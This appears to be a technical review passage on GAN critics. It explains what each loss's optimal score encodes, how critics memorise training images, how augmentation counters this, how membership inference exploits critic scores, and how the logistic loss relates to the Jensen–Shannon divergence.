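The optimal score is an average of the two targets, weighted by the two densities. With targets of 1 and 0, it equals $D^*$, the probability that the logistic critic produces after the sigmoid. With targets of 1 and −1, it equals $2D^*-1$. Mao and colleagues found that the two sets of targets performed similarly, but the neutral score is 0.5 with the first and 0 with the second. Applying a sigmoid to either score would be a mistake, since the first is already on the scale of a probability and the second is a simple rescaling of it.

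The density ratio is $(s-a)/(b-s)$, so an optimal least-squares critic contains as much information as a logistic one. A trained critic's scores are harder to convert. With targets of 1 and 0, a score of 0.98 means a ratio of 49 and a score of 0.99 means 99, so a small error near the target can roughly double the estimate. The network's output can also fall outside the range between the targets. A score of 1.1 would convert to a ratio of −11, but a density ratio can't be negative.

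The least-squares loss has a finite optimal score even where the supports of the real and generated distributions do not overlap, because it penalises any score beyond the target.

### Hinge

The hinge loss charges a real sample $\max(0,1-s)$ and a generated sample $\max(0,1+s)$. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss at one input is

$$p(1-s)+q(1+s) = p+q-s(p-q).$$

Between −1 and +1, the expected hinge loss at a given point is linear in the score $s$. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of real and generated samples there, the optimal score is +1 when $p$ is larger, −1 when $q$ is larger, and any value in that range when they are equal. Raising the score above +1 doesn't reduce the loss on real samples any further, but it keeps increasing the loss on generated ones.

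In the example, 90% of real images and 80% of generated ones are ordinary, so their optimal score under the logistic loss is 0.12. Under the hinge loss, ordinary images would contribute 1.69 to the expected loss if the critic scored them 0.12, but only 1.60 if it scored them +1. The hinge loss therefore pushes the critic towards a fully confident score for images that are almost equally common in both distributions.

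| Loss | Ordinary (ratio 1.125) | Blurry (ratio 0.45) | Rare (ratio 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.12 | −0.80 | 4.61 |
| Least squares, targets 1 and 0 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Least squares, targets 1 and −1 | 0.06 | −0.38 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The logistic and least-squares critics rank the three kinds in the same order, and one can compute the ratios from their scores. The hinge critic gives ordinary and rare images the same score, +1, even though their ratios are 1.125 and 100, so no calculation from the scores can separate them.

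In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same kind of critic by starting from the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a task. They train the critic to minimise an upper bound on this rate, using a score between 0 and 1. The optimal score is 1 where real samples are more common and 0 where generated ones are. This score doesn't contain the density ratio, so they fit that ratio separately to estimate the Bayes error of a finished generator.

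### Wasserstein

The Wasserstein loss is $-s$ for a real sample and $+s$ for a generated one. The right-hand side of the conversion formula is then 1 whatever the score, so the loss has no minimum wherever the densities differ, and the critic could keep lowering it without limit by moving its scores further apart. To prevent this, Wasserstein GANs limit the critic's slope so that the scores of two inputs differ by at most the distance between them.

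The largest gap this limit allows between the average real score and the average generated score is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn $q$ into $p$. This result is called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. A critic that achieves the gap is called a potential. Adding 5 to all its scores leaves the gap unchanged, since the 5 cancels between the two averages.

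Suppose every real sample lies at one point and every generated sample at another, a distance $d$ away. The slope limit allows their scores to differ by at most $d$, and the optimal Wasserstein critic's scores differ by exactly $d$. With $d=0.01$ the scores might be 0.01 and 0, and with $d=3$ they might be 3 and 0. An optimal logistic critic doesn't reflect this change in distance, because the density ratio is infinite at the real point and zero at the generated point in both cases.

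Now suppose the distributions overlap, with 60% of real samples and 40% of generated ones at the first point, and the rest at the second. The ratios become 1.5 and 0.67, but the best critic's scores still differ by $d$. The same two scores can therefore occur with either infinite or moderate ratios.

Wasserstein scores for the three kinds of image depend on the distances between them, so those distances must be chosen first. If blurry images lie at 0 on a line, ordinary ones at 1 and rare ones at 5, the optimal scores are 0, 1 and 5, though the same constant can be added to all three. Moving the rare images to 1.5 lowers their score to 1.5, although their ratio is still 100. A high score here means that an image is far from where the generator puts too much probability.

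### Comparing samples in pairs

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed scoring real and generated samples against each other. The paired version of the logistic loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;y\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x)-s(y)\big)\big].$$

To find the optimum, imagine being handed two samples, $x$ and $y$, and told that exactly one is real. The odds that it is $x$ are $p(x)q(y)$ to $q(x)p(y)$. The log-odds are therefore

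$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}-\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

and the difference between the two scores has to match this. Lee (2023), in *ComGAN*, concludes that the optimal score is the log density ratio plus a constant $k$, which the loss leaves undetermined. For the three kinds of image, scores of 10.12, 9.20 and 14.61 would be just as good as 0.12, −0.80 and 4.61. A score of zero has no special meaning, and a positive score is no evidence that an image is real.

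In principle, one can recover the constant $k$ from generated samples. If the generator can produce everything that occurs in reality, the true ratio averages exactly 1 over these samples, so $k$ is the logarithm of the average of $e^{s}$ over them. But when some ratios are extreme, a few samples dominate this average and the estimate becomes unreliable.

Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets the sigmoid of the score difference as the probability that a real sample is "more realistic" than a random generated one. In the example, the optimal critic gives the rare image a 0.99 probability of being more realistic than the ordinary one, only because the generator almost never makes the rare image.

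Other paired losses preserve less. Statisticians call the general problem bipartite ranking, and *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016) details its connections to estimating class probabilities. *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* (Uematsu and Lee, 2017) gives conditions under which the best scores for a convex paired loss put samples in the same order as the density ratio. Scores can keep this order without preserving the sizes of the ratios. With a paired least-squares loss and targets of 1 and −1, the ideal outputs for the example would be 0.43 for ordinary against blurry, 0.98 for rare against ordinary, and 0.99 for rare against blurry. But if each output is a difference of two scores, the third must equal the sum of the first two, 1.41. No set of scores can therefore produce all three ideal outputs, a conflict that Lee points out in general form.

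Training also determines large differences poorly in practice. In *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (2019), Jolicoeur-Martineau observes that the gradient of the paired logistic loss fades once the difference reaches about 2 or 3. The correct difference between rare and blurry images is 5.4, so the gradient would be weak well before training reached that value.

### What regularisation does to the score

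These optima, apart from the Wasserstein one, assume no limit on how abruptly the critic's score can change. GAN developers usually limit this with regularisation, a term or constraint that keeps the critic smooth. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues found that their loss hardly worked without it. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the FID was above 300 without a gradient penalty and 44.2 with one.

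The main methods constrain the slope in different places:

- Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights to limit how far the layer can stretch distances, which limits the slope of the whole critic.
- The one-centred gradient penalty, common in Wasserstein GANs, pushes the slope towards 1 at points between real and generated samples.
- Zero-centred penalties push the slope towards 0, at real samples (the R1 penalty) or at generated samples (R2).

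A slope limit keeps a logistic critic's scores close together when real and generated samples are close together. In the previous section's example, the two kinds of sample lie on parallel lines 0.01 apart. If the critic's slope can't exceed 1, its scores for the two lines can differ by at most 0.01, and the best it can do is 0.005 for real samples and −0.005 for generated ones. Its probabilities are then 0.501 and 0.499, even though every sample can be identified perfectly as real or generated. As with added noise, the score depends on a setting that the developer chose.

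Slope limits also make the losses more alike. When both scores are between −1 and 1, the hinge loss for a real and a generated sample adds up to 2 minus the difference of their scores, which is the Wasserstein loss plus a constant. If regularisation keeps all scores in this range, a hinge critic solves the Wasserstein problem. The logistic loss is also nearly linear around zero. A hinge critic returns graded scores such as 0.2 and 0.7 because of the limits on the network, since the hinge loss alone would push scores to −1 or +1.

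A smoothed critic may still classify correctly. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues describe two distributions that a classifier can separate without error. The best slope-limited score puts every sample on the correct side of ½, but the error-rate bound computed from that score is 1/8 instead of 0. So accuracy at the threshold is weak evidence that the sizes of the scores are right.

Gradient penalties act only at sampled points, so their effect is less uniform. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work showed that in an ordinary logistic GAN, R1 approximates adding Gaussian noise to the real samples and R2 does the same for generated ones, with the noise variance equal to the penalty strength. The score then approximates the log ratio of the two blurred densities. Huang and colleagues did not extend this proof to the paired loss. They also explain that the one-centred penalty still encourages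 a non-zero slope when the generator already matches the real distribution. The correct critic would then return the same score everywhere, so any differences in the trained critic's scores would come from the penalty.

### The losses in recent GANs

The StyleGAN series uses the logistic loss with R1. Huang and colleagues train R3GAN with the paired logistic loss and both R1 and R2. They argue that the ordinary loss lets the generator push all its samples just past a single boundary, and so leave out whole groups of images. A paired loss compares each generated sample with real ones, which in effect maintains a boundary near every real sample.

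To test this, they trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With both penalties, networks trained with the paired loss produced all 1,000 kinds, while those trained with the ordinary logistic loss produced 693. With R1 alone, training diverged under either loss. The new loss mattered less on photographs of faces, where it lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65. Changes to the network design then lowered it to about 7.05. Because R3GAN uses the paired loss, only differences between its scores are informative, and the two penalties smooth even those differences. Scores from two training runs are not on a common scale.

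Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues' BOLT-GAN applies a sigmoid to the network's output and a one-centred gradient penalty to the raw score. In the 20-pass comparison on CIFAR-10, its FID of 44.2 was well below the 60.0 of a Wasserstein GAN with the same network and penalty, but close to the 46.9 of a hinge GAN with spectral normalisation. Its outputs are easy to mistake for probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1. The loss rewards outputs for being on the correct side of ½, and gives no reason to expect that 80% of images with an output of 0.8 are real.

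Researchers who need the ratio itself still choose the logistic loss. *DMAD* (2026) and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both train a fast generator to imitate a slower diffusion model. Their critics compare noisy versions of the two kinds of sample, and the second paper uses its critic to obtain the log ratio its training rule requires. *DMAD* adds that the constant shift caused by unequal numbers of real and generated samples doesn't affect the generator's gradient.

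Drifting models, a type of generator introduced in 2026, show that a density-ratio score doesn't require a separate critic network. Training moves each generated sample towards nearby real samples and away from nearby generated ones, and the generator learns to produce the moved versions. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when nearness has Gaussian weights, this movement follows the slope of the log ratio of real to generated density. The program estimates both densities from the current batch by placing a small bell curve on every sample.

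Zhang and colleagues then used this log ratio as the logit of a real-or-generated classifier and trained an encoder, a network that computes image features, to sharpen the classification. Measuring distances between learned features instead of raw pixels lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 124.94 to 12.81. The score is a log ratio of blurred densities in a feature space that keeps changing, and it depends on which other images are in the batch. To stabilise training, Zhang and colleagues limited the size of each movement. In a shorter experiment, this lowered the FID from 27.41 to 21.57, while spectral normalisation of the encoder raised it to 31.82. Limiting the movement also doesn't change the score's formula, whereas spectral normalisation restricts the features used to compute it.

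The following table gives the critic's optimal output for each loss when real and generated samples have equal weight. For every loss except the Wasserstein loss, the output is for a critic without slope limits or penalties.

| Loss | Optimal output | What one can recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(p/q)$ | The density ratio, as $e^s$ |
| f-GAN | $f'(p/q)$ | The density ratio, if $f'$ is invertible |
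| Least squares, targets $b$ (real) and $a$ (generated) | $(bp+aq)/(p+q)$ | The density ratio, as $(s-a)/(b-s)$ |
| Hinge | +1 where $p>q$, −1 where $p<q$ | Which density is larger |
| Bayes-error bound | 1 where $p>q$, 0 where $p<q$ | Which density is larger |
| Wasserstein | A potential with slope at most 1, plus any constant | The distance between the distributions, from the gap in average scores; no density ratio |
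| Paired logistic | $\log(p/q)+k$ | The order of the ratios, and each ratio up to one common factor |

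## Whether the critic recognises real samples it has not seen

A critic that had learned the density ratio would score new photographs from the same source much like the training photographs, because $p/q$ doesn't depend on which photographs are in the training set, while one that had memorised individual photographs would score new ones lower. Several groups have run critics on held-out data to find out which has happened.

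### The BigGAN test

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reports an often-cited test of BigGAN, a model that generates images of a requested ImageNet class. BigGAN's critic receives the class label and trains with the hinge loss. The critic's loss approached zero during training, then jumped when the run collapsed and image quality suddenly broke down. Brock and colleagues suspected that the critic was memorising the training images, so they took critics from before the collapse and measured what share of ImageNet images these classified as real. The share was consistently above 98% on the training set. On the validation set it was between 50% and 55%, whichever regularisation they had used. They called this "no better than random guessing" and concluded that the critic memorises the training set.

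The conclusion about memorisation is sound. The two sets come from essentially the same source, so a critic whose scores depended only on $p$ and $q$ would accept about the same share of each. The gap of more than 40 percentage points must come from training the critic on only one of the sets.

Both sets contain only real images, so the figure of 50–55% is the share of unseen real images that the critic calls real. This share alone doesn't show whether the critic is guessing, because it would be guessing only if it also called about half of the generated images real. Brock and colleagues give no figure for generated images alongside the test. The table shows how balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on generated ones, changes with this missing figure, assuming that the critic calls 52.5% of unseen real images real.

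| Generated images rejected | Balanced accuracy | How many times likelier a real image is to be accepted than a generated one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1.05 |
| 80% | 66% | 2.6 |
| 98% | 75% | 26 |

A loss near zero suggests that the bottom row is the most accurate, because under the hinge loss a generated image adds nothing to the loss only if its score is −1 or lower. The critic would then be doing much better than chance. An unseen image that it classified as real would be very unlikely to have come from this generator, but a classification of "generated" would mean little, since the critic also gives it to nearly half of new photographs. But Brock and colleagues give the normal range of the loss as 0 to 3, so the share of generated images that the critic caught may have varied a good deal.

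Accuracy on real images alone can also make a critic look better than it is. In the earlier example with ordinary, blurry and rare images, the optimal critic accepts 91% of real images, seen or unseen. But it accepts 80% of generated ones too, so its balanced accuracy is only 55%.

### Why the share is not close to zero

A critic that only looked up memorised training images would classify none of the validation images as real. BigGAN's critic classifies about half of them as real, so this kind of memorisation cannot fully explain its scores.

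The critic could hardly store its training images. At a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels it has 88 million weights, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images with 49,152 colour values each, so there are fewer than 70 weights per image. The critic must recognise training images by a compressed set of features, some of which unseen photographs may share.

The critic may have learned partly general features of real photographs, which hold for about half of the new ones. Or its output may be close to arbitrary for any image unlike those it trained on, in which case about half the scores would be positive. The validation accuracy is consistent with both explanations. One could distinguish them by training two critics from different random starting weights and checking whether they accept the same unseen photographs. The critics would agree more often than chance if their features were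 general, but not if their outputs were arbitrary.

With less training data, critics behave more like the lookup table. In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BigGAN on CIFAR-10. Even with all 50,000 training images, the gap between the critic's training and validation accuracy kept growing. With 10% or 20% of the images, training accuracy soon approached 100% while validation accuracy fell below 30%. Validation accuracy here is probably the share of unseen real photographs that the critic accepts, as in the BigGAN test. If so, the critic rejected more than 70% of them. A measure that included equal numbers of real and generated images is less plausible, because reversing the critic's answers would then have given more than 70% accuracy.

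### Following the scores through training

Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Karras and colleagues plotted the actual scores for StyleGAN2 trained on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. The scores of real and generated images overlapped at the start of training, then drifted apart, and the scores of held-out photographs moved towards those of generated images. FID began to worsen at about the point where the overlap disappeared. This happened earlier with smaller training sets.

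To measure the drift, Karras and colleagues defined

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{validation}}]}{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{generated}}]},$$

where each term is the average score of one group of images. Suppose training photographs average 2, generated images −2 and held-out photographs −1. Then $r_v$ is 3/4, so held-out photographs have moved three quarters of the way from the training photographs to the generated images. A value of 0 means that the critic treats new photographs like the training ones, and a value of 1 means that it treats them like generated images.

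Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ratio. It therefore also works for Wasserstein and paired losses, which do not fix the zero point of the scores. However, it becomes unstable when training and generated images have nearly the same average score, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Held-out photographs are expensive when data are scarce, so Karras and colleagues also tried a measure without them:

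$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(s_{\text{train}})].$$

$r_t$ is the share of training images with positive scores minus the share with negative ones. BigGAN's critic gives positive scores to 98% of its training images, so its $r_t$ is 0.96. $r_t$ is weaker evidence of memorisation than $r_v$, because even a critic that generalised perfectly would give nearly every training photograph a positive score if the generator were poor. Its $r_t$ would then be close to 1, although its $r_v$ would be 0.

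Whether a critic recognises real samples it has not seen can depend on when in training it was saved. In *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and compared the critic's outputs for training, held-out and generated digits. In the first passes through the data, the critic gave high scores to both kinds of real digit and very low scores to generated ones, so it recognised real digits it had not seen. By pass 100, the generator had improved and all three groups scored alike. After several hundred passes, training digits scored high again, but held-out digits scored as low as generated ones.

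Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent held-out test in *ZeroDiff++*, which is about recognising classes of object without any training pictures of them. They studied an existing GAN that generates lists of 2,048 image features for a given class description. Its critic uses the Wasserstein loss with a one-centred gradient penalty. Throughout training, they subtracted the critic's score for held-out features from its score for training features. The difference kept growing and was larger for smaller training sets. So the drift also occurs with a different loss and with data that are not raw images. However, a raw difference in Wasserstein scores has no fixed scale, so part of the growth could come from all scores spreading out. Dividing by the gap between the scores for training and generated features, as in $r_v$, would rule this out.

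### What augmentation and more data change

In 2020 several groups independently arrived at the same remedy of distorting every image before it reaches the critic. Their methods randomly shift images, mask parts of them or change their colours, treating real and generated images in the same way. The critic then rarely receives the same photograph twice in the same form, which makes individual photographs harder to memorise.

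Zhao and colleagues showed that the distortions have to be present in both networks' updates. They trained BigGAN on all of CIFAR-10 with random shifts, masks and colour changes:

| Images that the program distorts | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, in the critic's update only | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, in both updates | 8.59 |

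If the program distorts only real images, the generator learns to produce images with masks and odd colours. If it distorts both real and generated images, but only when updating the critic, the generator trains against a critic that has never received an undistorted image. In that run, the critic classified more than 90% of distorted images correctly, both real and generated, but recognised fewer than 10% of the generator's undistorted images as generated. The generator's training made this failure worse, because it adjusted the generator to produce undistorted images that the critic would accept as real.

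Zhao and colleagues found that critics generalised better when images were distorted in both the critic's and the generator's updates. Stronger distortions generally kept the critic's validation accuracy higher and its training accuracy lower. The generators improved most when training data were scarce. With 1,000 face photographs, StyleGAN2's FID fell from 62.16 to 25.66, and with 30,000 it fell from 6.16 to 5.05.

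Karras and colleagues adjusted the amount of distortion during training by changing $a$, the probability of applying each transformation. They started $a$ at zero, and after every four batches they raised it slightly if $r_t$ was above a target and lowered it if $r_t$ was below. They settled on a target of 0.6, at which 80% of training images have positive scores. Adjusting $a$ in this way beat the best fixed probability they could find, and using $r_v$ as the signal worked as well. Scores of real and generated images kept overlapping, and training converged at every dataset size they tried. On MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from museum artworks, the FID fell from 57.26 to 18.22.

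More data reduces the need for distortions. With 2,000 faces, strong distortions gave the best results. With 10,000, applying them with high probability helped less. Karras and colleagues reached 140,000 faces by adding mirror images of the full set, and at that size every category of distortion made the FID worse. Making the critic smaller generally harmed the results and did not prevent overfitting.

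Distortions also limit what the critic can learn. If the program turned every image by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the critic could not learn which way up the originals were, and training would not push the generator to produce upright faces. Karras and colleagues proved that skipping the rotation some of the time solves this in principle, because upright images are then more common than images in any other orientation. In practice, they found that distortions rarely leaked into the generated images as long as the probability of applying them stayed below about 0.8.

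Such a critic has received few clean images during training. Karras and colleagues' full set contained 18 transformations, and if each were applied with probability 0.2, only about 2% of images would remain unaltered. A clean photograph is therefore an unusual input when the critic is reused, even if the photograph comes from the training set.

### Does a memorising critic harm the generator?

Brock and colleagues thought memorisation fitted the critic's role, which they saw as distilling the training data into a useful signal for the generator, not explicitly generalising. BigGAN's results lend this some support, since the model lowered the best FID on ImageNet from 18.65 to 7.4 even though its critic memorised the training data. They also compared generated images with the closest training images and found them visibly different, so the generator had not simply copied the data.

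Constraining the critic also made the generator worse. With the R1 penalty at its default strength, training no longer collapsed, but the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, fell by 45%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused a similar loss of quality. These results are weak evidence that memorisation is useful. The constrained critics still failed to generalise, with validation accuracy staying at 50–55% under every form of regularisation, so the experiments don't show how a generator would perform with a critic that did generalise.

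Augmentation provides a better test because it does narrow the gap between training and validation accuracy. Zhao and colleagues applied it to BigGAN on ImageNet, where Brock and colleagues had found memorisation. The FID fell from 7.62 to 6.80 with all the training images, and from 25.37 to 13.28 with a quarter of them. Memorisation thus seems to have worsened BigGAN's results even with the full dataset, and much more so with less data. However, Zhao and colleagues plotted validation accuracy for CIFAR-10, so the narrowing of the gap on ImageNet is an inference. Augmentation also spreads out the distributions of real and generated images and makes them overlap more, which might help the generator even if the critic had never memorised anything.

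A memorising critic could harm the generator through the gradients it supplies. Karras and colleagues inspected these gradients and found that, without augmentation, they became very simplistic as training went on. The critic had come to rely on a few features, so the generator could get everything else wrong without a penalty. With augmentation, the gradients stayed detailed.

Brock and colleagues considered a different mechanism. Once the critic scores every training image above the hinge loss's margin, the loss on real images is flat and only generated images affect the weights. Training on these pushes scores down until many real images fall below the margin, which triggers a sudden large correction. This would explain the sharp spikes they observed in the critic's weights. If so, a wider margin should help, because more images would keep contributing to the loss. They tried margins up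 to three times the usual width, but these neither reduced the spikes nor prevented collapse.

#### A generator repelled from real images

In *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, Gwern proposed that memorisation might be why GANs produce new images at all. On this account, training pushes the generator's samples towards real photographs, but the critic rejects any sample that comes too near without matching exactly. The generator therefore moves around the real images and learns to produce the possible images between them. This process breaks down when the critic memorises so well that it can always detect the generator's samples.

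*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* argues on theoretical grounds that an overfitted critic guides the generator towards individual training samples, because those are the points where the critic's output is high. The paper uses this to explain why GANs often produce only a few kinds of image.

An experiment by Shateri and colleagues bears on the disagreement. They trained GANs with three different critics on MNIST, then divided the average distance from a held-out digit to its nearest training digit by the same average for generated digits. A ratio above 1 means that generated digits lie closer to the training set than new real digits do. The ratio was 1.18 with the critic that overfitted most, and 0.98 and 0.96 with the other two. Generated digits were therefore closest to the training data when the critic memorised most, as the theory predicts, and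 Gwern's repulsion did not appear. However, this is one small experiment on simple images, and a generator that produced only typical digits could also lie close to the training set without copying it.

Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million images from Google's JFT-300M dataset. Training remained stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas runs on ImageNet usually collapsed. Gwern suggests that the JFT dataset was too large to memorise, and predicts that the critic would have been able to tell held-out JFT images from generated ones at well above chance. But Brock and colleagues ran their memorisation test only on the ImageNet models.

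Training repeats each image far more often on ImageNet than on JFT. With 2,048 images per batch and one batch per step, 150,000 steps on ImageNet present each training image about 240 times, while 500,000 steps on JFT present each one between three and four times. Even so, high accuracy on held-out JFT images would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because a more varied dataset is also harder for the generator to imitate, which makes the critic's task easier. The test would have to show that training and held-out images received similar scores.

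### The theory of critic generalisation

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* observes that if a finite set of real samples and a finite set of generated ones are drawn from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 they have no sample in common, even if the distributions are identical. A sufficiently flexible critic can therefore give 1 to every sample in the real set and 0 to every sample in the generated set, however good the generator is. Minimising the loss on these sets pushes the critic towards this separation, even when the correct output would be ½ everywhere.

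The problem remains with larger sets, because they are still disjoint. In the paper's example, a critic with two layers of 64 units was trained on samples from two bell curves. Even on the larger sample, which was big enough to characterise both distributions, its outputs looked very different from the theoretical optimum. But more data makes the perfect critic harder to reach. The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer can separate the sets if its number of weights is roughly proportional to the number of samples times the number of values in each. For real datasets, it estimates that this takes between a few million and a few hundred million weights, about the size of the critics in use.

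In actual training, only the real images repeat, because the generator produces new images for every update. This is why the critics in these experiments fail on new photographs but not on new generated images.

Memorisation also forces the critic's output to change abruptly. Suppose the critic always gives real training samples at least 0.75 and generated samples at most 0.25. If a generated sample is 0.01 from a real one, the output must rise by at least 0.5 between them, an average slope of at least 50. At a distance of 0.0001, the average slope is at least 5,000. One such gradient can outweigh all the others in a batch, and the generator then moves many of its samples towards the same training sample.

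The paper proposes a penalty that pushes the critic's slope towards zero along paths between generated and real samples. The optimal critic becomes flat as the two distributions come together, so the penalty pushes the critic towards that optimum. According to the paper's analysis, penalties at the samples themselves, such as R1, do not improve generalisation, because the critic can be flat at every sample and still rise steeply between them. Karras and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since StyleGAN2 uses R1 and its critic still overfitted.

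Other theoretical work concerns the size of the critic. In 2017 Arora and colleagues defined generalisation for GANs as a small difference between the distance the critic measures between the finite samples and the distance it would measure between the full distributions. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* recounts their finding that a generator can defeat a critic of limited capacity by memorising a moderate number of training examples, because the critic cannot detect the lack of variety. Zhang and colleagues later proved that generalisation is guaranteed if the set of functions available to the critic is small enough. Together, these results describe a trade-off in which a small critic treats new samples like old ones but misses real differences between the distributions, while a large critic can detect those differences but can also memorise. This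 may be why shrinking the critic didn't help Karras and colleagues.

Adding noise is another way to make memorisation harder. Ye and colleagues used a critic that compares noisy versions of real and generated features, and derived a tighter upper limit on its generalisation error than for a critic that compares clean features. The limit is tighter because noise makes the two distributions overlap, as it does in Arjovsky and Bottou's proposal. A tighter limit does not guarantee a smaller error in any particular run.

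### Finding training samples from their scores

If a critic gives training samples higher scores than other real samples, anyone who has the critic can use it to find out what it trained on. Security researchers call this membership inference. It matters for medical records, for example, because the presence of a record in the training data can reveal that somebody was a patient at a certain clinic.

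*LOGAN* (2017) introduced membership inference attacks on generative models, which try to identify the samples a model was trained on. The attacker has a pool of candidate samples, knows that $n$ of them were in the training set, and picks the $n$ that the critic scores highest. *LOGAN* reports that attackers with access to the trained model identified all the training samples. Attackers who could only obtain generated samples trained their own GAN on them and used its critic instead. They identified up to just over 80% of the training set.

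*GAN-Leaks* (2019) explains the accuracy of these scores by the critic's training, which widens the gap between its scores for training samples and for generated ones. This explanation is incomplete because the attacker has to tell training samples from other real samples. A critic that had learned the density ratio would also show a wide gap if the generator were poor, but its scores would be useless for the attack. The attack succeeds only to the extent that the critic has failed to generalise, so its success rate also measures memorisation.

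How long a GAN trains can greatly affect how many of its training images an attacker can identify. *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel, 2023) describes an earlier attack on a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker set the threshold so that 20% of images outside the training set were wrongly flagged as training images. When the DCGAN had trained for 100 passes through the data, the attack found slightly under 40% of the training images, about twice the 20% that random flagging would find. After 200 passes, it found almost all of them.

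Shateri and colleagues measured both the attack's success and the critic's overfitting. They trained each GAN on 10% of MNIST and gave the attacker the whole dataset, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The critic's outputs are on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is the difference between its average output for training digits and for held-out digits. The overlap compares the full distributions of the two groups' outputs and equals 1 if they are identical.

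| Critic | Gap in average output | Overlap of outputs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.55 | 0.50 | 60.4% |
| Strong | 0.15 | 0.66 | 54.4% |
| Mild | 0.03 | 0.86 | 31.9% |

An attacker using the mild critic's scores identified training digits about three times as often as by guessing, even though the average scores for training and new digits differ by only 0.03, which would pass a casual check for overfitting. Two groups with nearly the same average can differ in the spread of their scores, and the attacker uses only the highest ones. Showing that a critic scores new samples like its training samples therefore requires comparing the whole distributions of scores.

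Several defences work by reducing the critic's overfitting. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) describes one that divides the training data among several critics, so that none trains on all of it. Shateri and colleagues object that this is unsuitable for small datasets, which are the most prone to memorisation. They instead trained the generator to make the critic as uncertain as possible, which made the attack little better than guessing and slightly reduced sample quality.

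The simplest protection is to withhold the critic. Olagoke and colleagues point out that developers normally share only the generator. They found that attacks using only generated samples still reveal some training data, but generally less than similar attacks on other kinds of model. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) notes that a generator can generalise well while its critic leaks. Testing only the generated samples therefore doesn't establish that the critic is safe to release.

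## What the critic's loss says about the generator

People monitoring a training run usually watch the critic's loss instead of the scores of single images. The loss averages over batches, which removes much of the noise in individual scores. For an optimal logistic critic, this average measures how far the generated distribution is from the real one.

### The logistic loss and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

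Putting the optimal output $D^* = p/(p+q)$ into the logistic loss gives

$$L^* = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\right].$$

Write $m = (p+q)/2$ for an even mixture of the two distributions. Since $p+q = 2m$, each term contributes a constant $\log 2$ and a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture:

$$L^* = \log 4 - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = \log 4 - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q).$$

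The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler terms and is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the optimal critic's loss reaches $\log 4$, about 1.386, only when the generator matches the real distribution exactly.

The critic's loss is not very sensitive to rare failures, so a generator can leave out a whole kind of image and hardly affect the loss if that kind is uncommon. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, the optimal critic's loss is 1.356, and the missing rare images account for only 0.006 of the shortfall from 1.386.

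No trained critic can have a lower loss on the full distributions than the optimal one. Its loss $L$ therefore sets a lower limit on the divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) \ge \log 2 - \tfrac12 L.$$

A loss of 1.0 means the divergence is at least 0.19, but a loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ means only that it is at least zero, which is true of any two distributions. In the second case, the generator may be perfect, or the critic may be too weak to find its faults. A critic that gives every image the same score can't get below $\log 4$, however bad the generator is.

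A low loss is also ambiguous. The limit applies to averages over the real distribution, but the program averages over the training images. A critic that has memorised those images can have a loss near zero even if the generator is good.

### A critic that lags and forgets

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the critic reaches its optimum before every generator update and each update improves the resulting loss. Their proof adjusts the distribution directly, but actual training adjusts the generator's weights. They expected the critic to stay near its optimum in practice if the generator changes slowly enough.

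Each generator update leaves the critic slightly out of date. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, treat every version of the generator as a new classification task for the critic. The critic trains only on samples from the current version, so it can lose the ability to recognise earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

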